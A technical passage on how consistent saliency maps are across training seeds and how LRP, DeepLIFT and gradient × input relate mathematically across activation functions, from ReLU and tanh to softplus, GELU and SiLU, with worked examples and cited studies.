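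For SHAP maps of MNIST digits, consistency was 0.07 for a fully connected network and 0 for ResNet18. A support vector machine, a classifier whose training problem is convex, reached 0.94. On chest X-rays with and without signs of oedema, DenseNet-121 networks scored 0.33 with SHAP and 0.17 with integrated gradients. The DenseNet-121 networks began from the same kind of pretrained weights, which may partly explain why they scored higher than ResNet18.

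Two networks can have a consistency of 0 even if their maps are almost identical. Suppose the maps differ only in one corner pixel, which always scores 0 in one network and 0.01 in the other. A classifier can separate these maps perfectly, although a person would see no difference. Watson and colleagues wanted a measure that detects small changes, so their results show that the maps differ systematically, but not by how much.

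Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021), in *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, provide a better sense of scale. They compared the gradients of different networks for the same input, and also the gradients of a single network for different inputs:

| Dataset | Measure | Same input, different networks | Different inputs, same network |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | rank correlation | 0.25 | 0.01 |
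| Adult (income) | rank correlation | 0.83 | 0.09 |
| Seizure | rank correlation | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Fashion-MNIST | SSIM | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Colon tissue | SSIM | 0.82 | 0.18 |

On Fashion-MNIST, the saliency map depended more on which network produced it than on which garment was in the picture. The colon tissue maps were much more stable across networks. On German Credit, two networks shared on average just over one of their five most important features. How much the networks disagree depends heavily on the dataset, and also on the measure used. Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2023) found the same in *An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning*.

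### Averaging over networks

Woerl and colleagues propose training many networks and averaging their maps. Averaging n maps divides the independent part of the noise by √n, so 30 networks raise the signal-to-noise ratio 5.5-fold and 50 raise it sevenfold. Raising the ratio from r to t takes about (t/r)² networks. For the gradient of ResNet18 on Imagenette, a ratio of 1 takes 3 networks and a ratio of 3 takes 26. For SHAP on VGG19 with CIFAR-10, the same ratios take 16 and 142 networks, and correcting for chance about doubles both numbers.

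Training takes most of the extra time. A network that takes a day to train takes a month to train 30 times on the same machine, and each image then needs 30 maps. Woerl and colleagues did all their experiments on one PC with a single graphics card, but they chose Imagenette partly to limit the computation. For cases where training more networks is impossible, they point to Grad-CAM at the last layers as the method least affected by the initial weights.

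Black and colleagues also found that averaged gradients agreed more as the number of networks rose from 5 to 20. On the chest X-rays, Watson and colleagues saw almost no gain from an ensemble of three, which scored 0.34 against 0.33 for single networks. Three networks should raise the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor of only 1.7, and Watson and colleagues' sensitive classifier could easily detect the remaining differences.

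If a hospital predicts with the average logit of all 30 networks, the average gradient is exactly the gradient of that prediction. But if it uses only one network, the averaged map may highlight features that this network ignores. Averaging can also hide a split between groups of networks. *The Explainability Illusion* (2026) reports a vision transformer configuration in which three training seeds led to three different patterns, which it calls aligned explainability, inverted explainability and unexplainability. The mean of such maps might not describe any of the networks. Apicella and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the spread across networks along with any average.

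Summaries over many images can be more stable than individual maps. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) correlates the importance of image regions between models to find features that a network should not rely on. These correlations were largely stable across training seeds for ResNet50 and Inception v3.

### Unreliable maps or different functions?

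The maps may vary because they are unreliable, or because the networks learned different functions, which the maps correctly reflect. Watson and colleagues favour the second explanation. They measured how well each network's maps predicted its response to changes in the input, and found that this accuracy correlated only weakly with the maps' consistency. They also found that the final layers of their MNIST networks became similar during training while the middle layers stayed different.

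Equal accuracy is not evidence that two networks compute the same function. Black and colleagues prove that for any two-class classifier, another can predict the same labels everywhere and have almost arbitrary gradients away from the decision boundary. For example, one classifier could use the score x and predict class A whenever x is positive. Another could use the score sin(x) + 2 for positive x and sin(x) − 2 for negative x, joined by a steep line near zero. Both predict the same labels, but the correct gradient is 1 everywhere for the first and cos(x) nearly everywhere for the second.

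Two networks that output identical probabilities can still have different saliency maps. Adding the same function c(x) to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged but adds the gradient of c to every logit's map. Woerl and colleagues used the gradients of single logits, so some of the variation they measured could come from differences in c between networks. Comparing the gradients of the difference between two logits would remove this variation, because c cancels.

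Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026), in *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, provide more direct evidence from a task with a known answer. They fine-tuned language models to distinguish sentences that were identical except that one class contained "John" and the other "James". They then compared the LRP maps of 100 models, all with perfect accuracy, by correlating each map with the average of the others. The correlations were close to 1, and the maps highlighted the name. When a random word replaced "James", so that only the absence of "John" marked the second class, the correlations for that class fell to about 0.7. LRP maps were therefore stable when a single obvious word identified the class. However, the seed changed only the data order, dropout and the final classification layer, while the rest of each model started from the same pretrained weights.

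More data should also leave less room for different solutions. Apicella and colleagues report that *Can we Agree?* (2023) found that explanations become more stable as the training set grows.

Some explanation methods, such as SHAP and LIME, usually rely on random samples, so two runs on the same network can give different results. *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025) measured this effect separately from that of training, using networks that predict students' success in online courses. Its explanation method altered the input until the prediction changed. The importance scores varied much more across five training seeds than across five seeds for the explanation method. A similar check for SHAP would show whether its low ratio comes from the networks or from sampling.

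Comparing saliency methods on one network also helps show whether a bias comes from the model or the method. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) argues that if a bias came only from the model, every method would show it for the same model and seed. If one method highlights the first word of every sentence and the others don't, the method is more likely to be the cause.

Watson and colleagues tested each network only with its own maps. The most informative experiment would exchange maps between networks. An experimenter could blur the regions that network A's map ranks highest, measure how far the scores of networks A and B fall, then do the same with B's map. If each network's score falls more when the blurred regions come from its own map, the maps contain real information about how the networks differ. If each score falls equally with either map, the variation between the maps is probably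 noise.

Whether the maps differ matters more for some uses than for others. A developer debugging one network needs to know what that network does, even if another would do something else. A researcher who wants to learn which features of a tissue sample predict a disease can't rely on one network's map, because even a correct map can miss features that another network would have used.

### Changing the scheme instead of the seed

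All of these measurements vary only the seed, not the initialisation scheme. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) argues that the scheme matters more to training than the exact starting values, and cites a network from He and colleagues' experiments that converged under one scheme but failed to converge under another. The scaling result for plain ReLU layers doesn't settle the matter for trained networks, because a different initial scale changes the course of training and so can change the final map.

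None of the studies above compares the saliency maps of equally accurate networks trained from Glorot, He and orthogonal weights. *On the Relationship Between Explanation and Prediction* (Karimi, Muandet and colleagues, 2022) includes hyperparameters and random initialisation in a causal analysis of saliency maps, but its main finding is that the link between maps and predictions is weaker than it should be, especially in networks that perform well.

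Two experiments compare initialisation schemes but not saliency maps. *Distilled Datamodel with Reverse Gradient Matching* (2024) trained convolutional networks from He, normal and Glorot weights and estimated how much each training image influenced the result. The estimates were similar for all three schemes, though they diverged as the training set grew. *Analyzing the Hidden Activations of Deep Policy Networks* (2021) compared He, orthogonal and two unusual distributions in networks that choose actions. The hidden activations remained organised by reward in all four cases. Both results suggest that networks trained from different schemes have something in common, but they can still rank pixels differently.

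A comparison of saliency maps from networks with different initial weights would have to match the networks' accuracy first. Otherwise, different maps might only mean that one network had learned less. *Initialization of ReLUs for Dynamical Isometry* (2018) found that fully connected networks with He weights lost accuracy as they got deeper, up to ten hidden layers, while those with orthogonal weights trained stably.

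A study comparing initialisation schemes would also need many seeds for each scheme. With the signal-to-noise ratio that Woerl and colleagues measured for ResNet18 gradients on Imagenette, the maps from one He network and one Glorot network would have a similarity of about 0.26 even if the scheme had no effect. In that case, the average maps from 30 networks per scheme should have a similarity of about 0.91, so a clearly lower value would be evidence that the scheme itself changes the map.

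## When do LRP and DeepLIFT equal gradient × input, and what happens when they do not?

Adebayo and colleagues tested LRP and DeepLIFT only on ReLU networks, but the two methods' formulas are enough to answer much of the first referee's question about other activation functions. Both methods compute gradient × input with a different multiplier in place of the derivative at every activation function. With ReLU, the result is often the same as gradient × input. With tanh, the different multiplier matters when units saturate, and with softplus or sigmoid it can make the LRP scores enormous.

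### The two rules

Take a unit j that receives inputs xᵢ with weights w_ji and a bias b_j. Its weighted sum is z_j = Σᵢ w_ji·xᵢ + b_j, and its output is f(z_j). LRP starts from the class score and passes it back as a quantity called relevance. Under ε-LRP, input i receives

Rᵢ = Σ_j [w_ji·xᵢ / (z_j + ε·sign(z_j))] · R_j,

where R_j is the relevance of unit j. Apart from ε, the fraction is input i's share of the weighted sum. If two inputs contribute 3 and −1 to a sum of 2, and the unit has a relevance of 4, they receive 6 and −2. The activation function doesn't appear in the formula because LRP passes a unit's relevance through it unchanged, which is the identity rule.

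DeepLIFT works with differences from a baseline input x̄. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, run the network on the baseline first and record each unit's weighted sum z̄_j and output f(z̄_j). The backward pass starts from the difference between the two class scores. With the Rescale rule, the simpler of their two rules for activation functions, input i receives

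Rᵢ = Σ_j [w_ji·(xᵢ − x̄ᵢ) / (z_j − z̄_j)] · R_j.

The bias is the same in both runs, so it cancels in the denominator and receives no score. If z_j is very close to z̄_j, DeepLIFT uses the ordinary derivative to avoid dividing by a tiny number.

### One backward pass, three multipliers

Ancona and colleagues showed that both rules are ordinary backpropagation with a different factor at each activation function. The proof moves down one layer at a time. Suppose that the relevance of unit j is its output times some number m_j that came from the layers above:

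R_j = f(z_j) · m_j.

This is true at the top, where the relevance is the class score and m is 1. If we ignore ε and put this into the LRP rule, we get

Rᵢ = xᵢ · Σ_j w_ji · [f(z_j)/z_j] · m_j.

The relevance of input i is again its value times a number computed from the layer above, so the same step works for the next layer down. At the input layer, each pixel's score is its value times the number computed for that pixel. Backpropagation computes the gradient in the same way, except that it uses the derivative f′(z_j) where LRP uses f(z_j)/z_j.

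For DeepLIFT, the proof starts from R_j = (f(z_j) − f(z̄_j)) · m_j and leads to a third factor. These factors are the local multipliers:

| Method | Local multiplier | Final step |
|---|---|---|
| gradient × input | f′(z) | multiply by x |
| ε-LRP, with negligible ε | f(z)/z | multiply by x |
| DeepLIFT (Rescale) | (f(z) − f(z̄))/(z − z̄) | multiply by x − x̄ |

On a graph of the activation function, f′(z) is the slope at the current point. DeepLIFT uses the slope of the line from the baseline point to the current point, and LRP uses the slope of the line from the origin to the current point. LRP's slope is the function's average slope between 0 and z only if the graph passes through the origin.

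An experimenter can therefore compute LRP by replacing the derivative with another factor in the software. Ancona and colleagues give a few lines of code for this, but their code adds ε without matching its sign to that of z. When z is negative, this moves the denominator towards zero. For tanh with z = −0.0011 and ε = 0.001, the multiplier would be 11, whereas the correct sign would give about 0.5. A ReLU network avoids nearly all of this error because ReLU outputs zero for any negative z.

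### Why ReLU makes LRP equal gradient × input

For ReLU, f(z)/z is z/z = 1 when z is positive and 0/z = 0 when z is negative, the same values as the derivative. Two papers proved the equality before Ancona and colleagues derived it from the multipliers. Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just A Black Box*, wrote out two successive layers and noticed that the activation of the unit between them appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels. Kindermans, Müller and colleagues (2016), in *Investigating the influence of noise and distractors*, proved it by working down the layers and treating each bias as an extra input with the value 1. The equality still holds with max-pooling, because both methods send the whole signal to the largest unit in the window.

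The equality requires a negligible ε. With a larger ε, the multiplier for an active ReLU is z/(z + ε), which is below 1. At ε = 0.1, a unit with z = 2 passes on 95% of the signal and one with z = 0.1 passes on half. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) uses ε = 0.1 in every layer of a ReLU network and describes the resulting scores as similar to gradient × input but more smoothly distributed. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) warns that with a small ε, numerical inconsistencies can still occur in very deep networks.

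Whether LRP equals gradient × input also depends on how it treats biases. Take a ReLU unit whose two inputs contribute 3 and 0, with a bias of −1, so that its output is 2. Gradient × input gives (3, 0). LRP gives the same scores if the denominator includes the bias, and the bias itself receives the remaining −1. If an implementation leaves the bias out of the denominator, LRP gives (2, 0). *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis* (Arras, Montavon and colleagues, 2017) describes an optional third version, which divides the bias equally among the inputs and gives (2.5, −0.5). The second input then has a negative score although it contributed nothing.

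"Piecewise linear" is too broad a condition, although both the referee and the 2016 paper by Shrikumar and colleagues use it. LRP and gradient × input agree at every z only if f(z) = z·f′(z). This holds for positively homogeneous functions, whose graphs are two straight lines that meet at the origin. ReLU and leaky ReLU, which has a small slope for negative inputs, both qualify. A ReLU capped at 6 is also piecewise linear, but at z = 8 its derivative is 0 and f(z)/z is 0.75.

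Dejl, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Hidden Conflicts in Neural Networks and Their Implications for Explainability*, provide an indirect check of whether the methods agree. They trained or downloaded MLPs for seven tabular datasets and measured infidelity, an attribution's error in predicting how the output changes when the inputs change. Gradient × input and LRP had the same infidelity to every printed digit on six datasets, for both small and large changes. On the COMPAS criminal-justice data, both scored 12.85 for small changes, while DeepLIFT scored 12.01. They differed on Covertype, a dataset on forests, where gradient × input scored 625.75 and LRP scored 616.78. A different activation function or the numerical details of the LRP software could explain this gap.

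### When LRP equals DeepLIFT

Ancona and colleagues give different conditions for LRP and DeepLIFT to agree. The baseline must be all zeros, the network must have no biases, and the activation function must satisfy f(0) = 0, as ReLU and tanh do. The baseline then produces zeros in every layer, so z̄ and f(z̄) are both 0 and the DeepLIFT multiplier reduces to f(z)/z. If the network also uses only ReLU activations, LRP, DeepLIFT and gradient × input all give the same map.

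Trained networks usually have biases, which can make DeepLIFT differ from gradient × input and LRP even with ReLU. Shrikumar et al. (2017) illustrate this with a single unit, ReLU(x − 10). At x = 11 the output is 1, but gradient × input and LRP both give x a score of 11, leaving −10 for the bias. DeepLIFT compares this output with the output at x = 0, which is 0, and gives x a score of 1. The gradient × input score also jumps from 0 to 10.01 when x moves from 9.99 to 10.01, although the output rises by only 0.01.

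Their other argument for differences from a baseline is saturation, in which a unit has reached a flat part of its curve and no longer responds to small changes. Their example is the earlier function 1 − ReLU(1 − x) with two inputs:

y = 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂).

As x₁ + x₂ increases from 0 to 1, the output rises steadily from 0 to 1, then stays there. At (1, 1) the ReLU is off, so gradient × input and LRP both give zero for both inputs. Setting either input to zero doesn't change the output, so occluding one input at a time also gives zero for both. The ReLU's weighted sum and output are both 1 at the baseline (0, 0), but −1 and 0 at (1, 1). The DeepLIFT multiplier is therefore (0 − 1)/(−1 − 1) = 0.5, and each input gets a score of 0.5. The scores sum to the full change in the output.

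In their 2016 paper, Shrikumar and colleagues trained a CNN to detect DNA sequences that contain two short patterns, GATA and CAGATG. On the sequence they display, gradient × input missed GATA, while DeepLIFT found both patterns. The hidden layers used parametric ReLU, a ReLU variant with a learned slope for negative inputs. This activation is positively homogeneous, so LRP with a negligible ε would match gradient × input on this network and also miss GATA.

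But DeepLIFT's advantage depends on the baseline. Shrikumar and colleagues recommend choosing one that suits the question, such as a black image for MNIST digits. For DNA, they use the background frequencies of the four letters, or average the results from using shuffled copies of the sequence as baselines.

The Rescale rule also shares some failures with the other two methods. The smaller of two positive numbers is x₁ − ReLU(x₁ − x₂). For x₁ = 5 and x₂ = 3, all three methods give scores of 0 and 3, although the result depends on both numbers. Dejl and colleagues describe a related case, ReLU(0.9·x₁ − x₂) at (1, 1). The second input cancels the effect of the first, so the unit stays off and all three methods give both inputs a score of zero. RevealCancel, the second rule for activation functions in the 2017 DeepLIFT paper, treats positive and negative contributions separately to detect such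 cases.

### Softplus and the missing zero

The methods can differ much more when f(0) is not zero. Suppose a single softplus unit receives the inputs 1.00 and 0.99, with weights of 1 and −1 and no bias. Its weighted sum is 0.01 and its output is ln(1 + e^0.01) ≈ 0.698. With a baseline of zeros, the scores are:

| Method | Local multiplier | First input | Second input | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
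| ε-LRP, with negligible ε | 69.8 | 69.8 | −69.1 | 0.698 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.501 | 0.501 | −0.496 | 0.005 |
| gradient × input | 0.502 | 0.502 | −0.497 | 0.005 |

LRP gives scores about 139 times as large as those of the other two methods. We can see the reason by splitting its multiplier into two parts:

f(z)/z = f(0)/z + (f(z) − f(0))/z.

The first part is 0.693/0.01 = 69.3, and the second, the average slope between 0 and z, is about 0.501. Softplus outputs 0.693 even when its weighted sum is zero, and LRP has to assign this amount to the inputs in proportion to their contributions, 1.00 and −0.99, which nearly cancel. The scores grow as z approaches zero.

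LRP scores can also have the wrong sign. If we swap the two inputs, z becomes −0.01 and the LRP multiplier becomes −68.8. The first input still pushes the output up and its value has changed by only 0.01, but its score falls from 69.8 to −68.1. Gradient × input and DeepLIFT don't have this problem because the derivative of softplus is always positive.

The stabiliser ε limits the size of the scores but makes them depend on its value, which is arbitrary. In the example, ε = 0.001 lowers the LRP multiplier to 63.5 and ε = 0.1 lowers it to 6.3.

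If the weighted sums in a layer of 512 units follow a standard normal distribution, about four of them lie within 0.01 of zero. Each of these units multiplies the backward signal by 69 or more in size, whereas a unit with a weighted sum of 1 multiplies it by 1.3. A few units can therefore determine most of the map. This is consistent with the LRP maps that Ancona and colleagues produced for softplus and sigmoid networks, in which the scores were concentrated on a few pixels. They suggest the large multipliers as a likely cause but do not prove it.

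Sigmoid has the same problem because its output at zero is 0.5. For ReLU and tanh, f(0) is zero, so the first part of the multiplier is zero. As z approaches zero, the tanh multiplier approaches the ordinary derivative and stays finite even without ε.

### Tanh and the scale of the weights

With tanh, LRP and gradient × input agree near zero and separate as the unit saturates. Dividing one multiplier by the other gives a simple formula for the gap, sinh(2z)/(2z):

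| z | f(z)/z (LRP) | f′(z) (gradient) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.9999 | 0.9996 | 1.0003 |
| 0.5 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.42 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 6.8 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.0013 | 186 |

Both multipliers are valid, but they measure different effects. Suppose a tanh unit has a weighted sum of 2, with 100 inputs contributing 0.02 each. Removing one input lowers the output by 0.0014. Gradient × input gives each input a score of 0.0014, which matches this change, while LRP gives 0.0096. Removing all 100 inputs lowers the output by 0.96. The LRP scores sum to exactly this amount, while the gradient × input scores sum to only 0.14. Which method to use depends on whether we want the effect of changing one feature slightly or the contribution of all the features together.

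The choice of method can also reverse the ranking of inputs. In the earlier network tanh(2cx₁) + tanh(cx₂), where c scales the weights, gradient × input at (1, 1) ranks the second input higher when c = 1, while LRP ranks the first higher, with scores of 0.96 and 0.76. At c = 0.1, both methods give nearly the same scores, about 0.20 and 0.10.

The scale of the random weights therefore determines how far the methods differ in a randomised tanh network. We can estimate this for a network with 784 inputs, all equal to 1 or −1, and two hidden layers of 512 units, with zero biases:

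| Hidden layer | Typical z, standard deviation 0.01 | Ratio of multipliers | Typical z, He weights | Ratio of multipliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| first | 0.28 | 1.05 | 1.41 | 3.0 |
| second | 0.06 | 1.00 | 1.02 | 1.9 |

Here "typical" means one standard deviation from zero. LRP and gradient × input produce almost the same map with the smaller weights, but with He weights their multipliers differ by a factor of two or three, and by more for the most saturated units.

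Differences between LRP and gradient × input affect how to interpret a randomisation test. Suppose the test replaces the weights of a trained tanh network that has many saturated units with very small random weights. The two methods' maps could look quite different for the trained network but would be nearly the same after randomisation. The methods could then get different similarity scores because their trained maps differed, not because one method is more sensitive to the weights. With He initialisation, the randomised maps would differ too.

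### Experiments with four activation functions

Ancona and colleagues trained an MLP and a CNN on MNIST with ReLU, tanh, sigmoid and softplus activations. The MLP had two hidden layers of 512 units. The CNN had two convolutional layers with 32 and 64 filters, a max-pooling layer and a fully connected layer of 128 units. Test accuracy was between 97.9% and 98.1% for the MLPs and between 98.6% and 99.1% for the CNNs. The networks were about equally accurate, so if a saliency method fails with one activation function, poor training is unlikely to be the reason.

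They needed a measure that doesn't rely on people judging which map looks best. They illustrated the difficulty with a picture of a zero and a CNN with sigmoid units. Integrated gradients highlighted the empty middle of the digit, which seems sensible, while the map from occluding single pixels did not. But when they removed pixels in the order of their scores, the occlusion order changed the output more over the first 20 or so pixels, and the integrated gradients order changed it more after that.

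This led Ancona and colleagues to a property called Sensitivity-n. A map satisfies it if, for every set of n features, the sum of their scores equals the change in the output when all n are set to zero. If n is the total number of features, this is completeness with a zero baseline. A single map usually can't satisfy the property for every n. For example, ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) outputs 1 at (1, 1). Setting either input to zero lowers the output to 0, so Sensitivity-1 requires scores of 1 and 1. Setting both to zero has the same effect, so Sensitivity-2 requires the scores to sum to 1. Ancona and colleagues prove that the methods they study satisfy the property for all n only if the model is linear, or behaves linearly on the task.

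They therefore measured how close each method comes. For a given image and value of n, they drew 100 random sets of n features and computed the Pearson correlation between each set's summed scores and the actual change in the output. They averaged the correlations over 1,000 samples and repeated the test for n from 1 to about 80% of the features. Besides the MNIST networks, they tested a CNN on CIFAR-10, Inception v3 on ImageNet, and two networks that classify film reviews as positive or negative.

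| Method | Finding |
|---|---|
| ε-LRP | same as gradient × input with ReLU; fails with sigmoid and softplus |
| DeepLIFT | very close to integrated gradients, except in a recurrent network |
| gradient × input | closest of the gradient-based methods to single-feature occlusion in some cases, such as the tanh MLP |
| single-feature occlusion | exact at n = 1, with a correlation that falls as n grows |

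The softplus example would lead us to expect this result for LRP. A correlation ignores the overall size of the scores, so large multipliers alone would not lower it. The multipliers must have changed the pattern of the map, which happens when a few units have much larger multipliers than the rest or multipliers of the wrong sign.

The result for the tanh MLP also makes sense, because removing one of the 784 pixels changes each weighted sum only a little, so the slope at the current point predicts the effect well. DeepLIFT and LRP use average slopes from the baseline or the origin to the current point, which suit larger changes better.

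DeepLIFT is close to integrated gradients because both average slopes between the baseline and the input. Integrated gradients averages the gradient of the whole network, while DeepLIFT averages the slope of each activation function separately and then multiplies the averages. DeepLIFT is much faster but generally gives a different result. Ancona and colleagues consider it a good approximation of integrated gradients in practice, especially for simple models.

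Ancona and colleagues show the correlations as curves without a table of values, so we can't say exactly how far LRP fell behind with softplus. They scaled the MNIST images so that black is −1 and white is 1, which makes zero a medium grey. Removing a feature therefore meant setting a pixel to grey, and black background pixels could receive large scores. On Inception v3, all the gradient-based methods predicted poorly whether a feature raised or lowered the class score. The tests of sigmoid, tanh and softplus cover only small networks on MNIST.

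### Products and gates

The recurrent network in these experiments was an LSTM, which processes a text word by word and keeps a memory of earlier words. It controls the memory with gates. A gate is a sigmoid unit whose output, between 0 and 1, multiplies another signal, usually the output of a tanh unit. The LRP and DeepLIFT formulas cover only weighted sums and functions of a single variable, so both methods need an extra rule for these products.

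When Ancona and colleagues used the ordinary derivative for products, DeepLIFT lost completeness. Their example is ReLU(x₁ − 1) · ReLU(x₂). At (2, 1) both factors are 1, so the output is 1, and at the zero baseline it is 0. In the first factor, the ReLU's input rises from −1 to 1 and its output from 0 to 1, so the DeepLIFT multiplier is 0.5 and x₁ gets a score of 2 × 0.5 × 1 = 1. The second factor has a multiplier of 1, so x₂ also gets 1. The scores sum to 2 instead of 1 because DeepLIFT assigns the whole product to each factor. Integrated gradients gives 0.75 and 0.25, which sum to 1.

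This failure comes from using the ordinary derivative for products, which DeepLIFT doesn't have to do. The 2016 version by Shrikumar and colleagues included a rule that multiplies the change in each factor by the average of the other factor's baseline and current values. In the example, this halves both scores to 0.5, which restores completeness.

For LRP, Arras and colleagues proposed in 2017 that the gate should receive no relevance and the signal it multiplies should receive all of it. They reasoned that the gate has already had its effect in the forward pass, where it determined how much of the signal reached the later layers. The signal's multiplier is then the ordinary derivative with the gate held constant. The rule also keeps the gate's sigmoid out of the backward pass, so relevance passes only through the tanh units, for which f(0) = 0. The sigmoid outputs 0.5 at zero, so including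 it could cause the same explosion as in the softplus example.

They tested this on an LSTM that rates sentences from film reviews on a five-point scale from very negative to very positive. LRP distinguished words that supported a rating from words that counted against it. The method they compared it with, the squared gradient, could not do this because it is never negative, so the comparison was an easy test for LRP.

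Arras, Osman and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations*, ran a better comparison that included gradient × input and other LRP rules for products. They first trained 50 LSTMs, each with a single hidden unit, to subtract one number in a sequence from another, and averaged the results. The correct scores are known for this task because the first number should count positively and the second negatively. They then used the film-review LSTM and removed up to three words from each sentence, starting with the highest-scoring. On the scale for this second test, 0 means accuracy fell no more than with random removal, and 100 means it fell as much as with an occlusion method that measures each word's effect directly.

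| Method | Subtraction: correlation with first number | Subtraction: correlation with second number | Removing words from reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| gradient × input | 0.98 | −0.99 | 66 |
| LRP, signal takes all | 0.99 | −0.99 | 97 |
| LRP, half to the gate | 0.08 | −0.29 | −3 |
| LRP, proportional to the two values | 0.03 | −0.08 | 15 |

The results depended heavily on which LRP rule was used for products. Two of the rules were nearly useless on the subtraction task, although they also conserve relevance at each product, apart from the effect of the stabiliser. The rule that gives all the relevance to the signal did as well as gradient × input on subtraction and clearly better on the reviews. We can't tell how much of its advantage on the reviews came from the gates and how much from the tanh multipliers, because the two methods treat both differently. Computing gradient × input with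 the gates held constant could separate the two effects.

DeepLIFT also works when the Rescale rule is combined with the same rule for gates. In *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphological agreement* (2018), the test documents combine passages from different sources, and the highest-scoring word should come from a passage of the right class. In the first set of results, LRP found such a word in 91% of cases on an LSTM and DeepLIFT in 94%. On a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a simpler recurrent network, the figures were 92% and 91%. DeepLIFT's failure in Ancona and colleagues' experiments is therefore weak evidence about how the method performs with a suitable rule for gates. Arras and colleagues make the same objection about LRP, and call the earlier results for recurrent networks "not conclusive".

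### Does LRP need to approximate a gradient?

Supporters of LRP can reply that it is meant to divide the class score among the inputs while conserving the total, not to approximate the gradient. Ancona and colleagues accept this in part. They claim only that ε-LRP is a gradient-based method for certain activation functions, not that gradient-based methods are better in general. The film-review results support the reply, since LRP differed from gradient × input there and better predicted the effect of removing words.

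LRP also has a separate theoretical basis, deep Taylor decomposition. This method approximates each unit's relevance with a linear function around a chosen reference point, then uses the terms of that function to divide the relevance among the units below. *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2016) derives one of the αβ rules this way for ReLU networks. The justification in *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (2019) for giving all the relevance to the signal is exact only if ReLU or the identity function replaces the LSTM's tanh. Deep Taylor decomposition therefore offers less support for LRP outside ReLU networks, where a separate justification is most needed.

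Conservation alone doesn't make the scores meaningful either. In the softplus example, the LRP scores of 69.8 and −69.1 sum to the output of 0.698, apart from rounding, but we can learn almost nothing from the individual scores about how either input affected the output.

We can remove the problem by writing softplus as a shifted function, ln(1 + e^z) − ln 2, plus the constant ln 2, and moving the constant into the biases of the next layer. The network's output stays the same for every input, and the shifted function is zero at z = 0. The LRP scores in the example then fall to 0.501 and −0.496, the same as those of DeepLIFT. The same change works for sigmoid, because subtracting 0.5 from it leaves ½·tanh(z/2), which is also zero at z = 0. Two networks that behave identically can therefore have very different ε-LRP maps, depending on whether a constant belongs to the activation function or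 to the next bias. Ancona and colleagues report no tests with shifted functions, so it isn't clear how much of LRP's failure on their sigmoid and softplus networks this change would fix.

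## How do LRP and DeepLIFT handle GELU and SiLU?

ε-LRP fails with softplus and sigmoid because both functions have a nonzero output at zero. GELU and SiLU are zero at zero, and they are the functions that matter most in current networks. BERT and GPT-2, two much-studied language models, use GELU, as most image transformers do. The Llama language models use SiLU inside a component called SwiGLU. LRP scores don't explode on these networks, but they still differ from gradient × input, sometimes even in sign.

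A bad backward rule could now change a model's answer as well as its saliency map. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (Allouche and Keshet, 2026) uses LRP scores while a model answers a question about an image. The method adjusts the model's internal values until the image receives more of the relevance, which makes the model less likely to describe objects that aren't there.

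### Two multipliers, sometimes with opposite signs

GELU is z · Φ(z) and SiLU is z · sigmoid(z). In both, the second factor is a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that scales z. The LRP multiplier f(z)/z equals this gate, so it stays between 0 and 1 however close z comes to zero.

The gradient has an extra term because the gate also changes with z. For GELU it is

f′(z) = Φ(z) + z · φ(z),

where φ(z) is the height of the standard normal curve at z. For SiLU, the extra term is z · sigmoid(z) · (1 − sigmoid(z)).

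| z | GELU: LRP | GELU: gradient | SiLU: LRP | SiLU: gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.02 | −0.09 | 0.12 | −0.09 |
| −1 | 0.16 | −0.08 | 0.27 | 0.07 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.84 | 1.08 | 0.73 | 0.93 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 1.09 | 0.88 | 1.09 |

LRP and gradient × input can give scores with opposite signs where GELU and SiLU are negative. Suppose a GELU unit has one input of 1 with a weight of −1, so z = −1 and the output is −0.159. LRP gives the input a score of −0.159, and gradient × input gives it +0.083. Removing the input would raise the output to 0, so the LRP score correctly describes the input's whole effect. But reducing the input slightly, to 0.9, lowers the output to −0.166, and the gradient correctly describes this small change.

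GELU slopes downwards for z below about −0.75, and SiLU for z below about −1.28. If the weighted sums in a layer follow a standard normal distribution, 23% of GELU units and 10% of SiLU units fall in these ranges. These units have small multipliers, so they usually affect the map less than the active units do.

### Holding the gate constant

A programmer can get the LRP multiplier without writing a new backward pass. Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues (2024), in *MambaLRP*, rewrite SiLU as

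z · [sigmoid(z)]_const,

where the brackets mark a value that the software treats as a fixed number when it computes derivatives. PyTorch has a command for this, detach. The network's output stays the same, but the derivative is now the gate alone. GELU works the same way with Φ(z). ReLU needs no change because its gate is 0 or 1 and doesn't vary with z, except at zero.

This also shows why the identity rule conserves relevance. Let g be the derivative of the class score with respect to the unit's output. The relevance of the output is g · f(z). With the gate held constant, the relevance of the weighted sum is z · gate · g, which is the same number. With the ordinary gradient it is

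g · f(z) + g · z² · gate′(z),

and the second term is surplus. For a GELU unit at z = 1, the surplus is 29% of the output. In a chain of twelve such units, with weights that bring z back to 1 each time and no biases, gradient × input would give the input a score 21 times as large as the final output. In a real network, some of these errors cancel, since they can have either sign, but the total is no longer tied to the class score.

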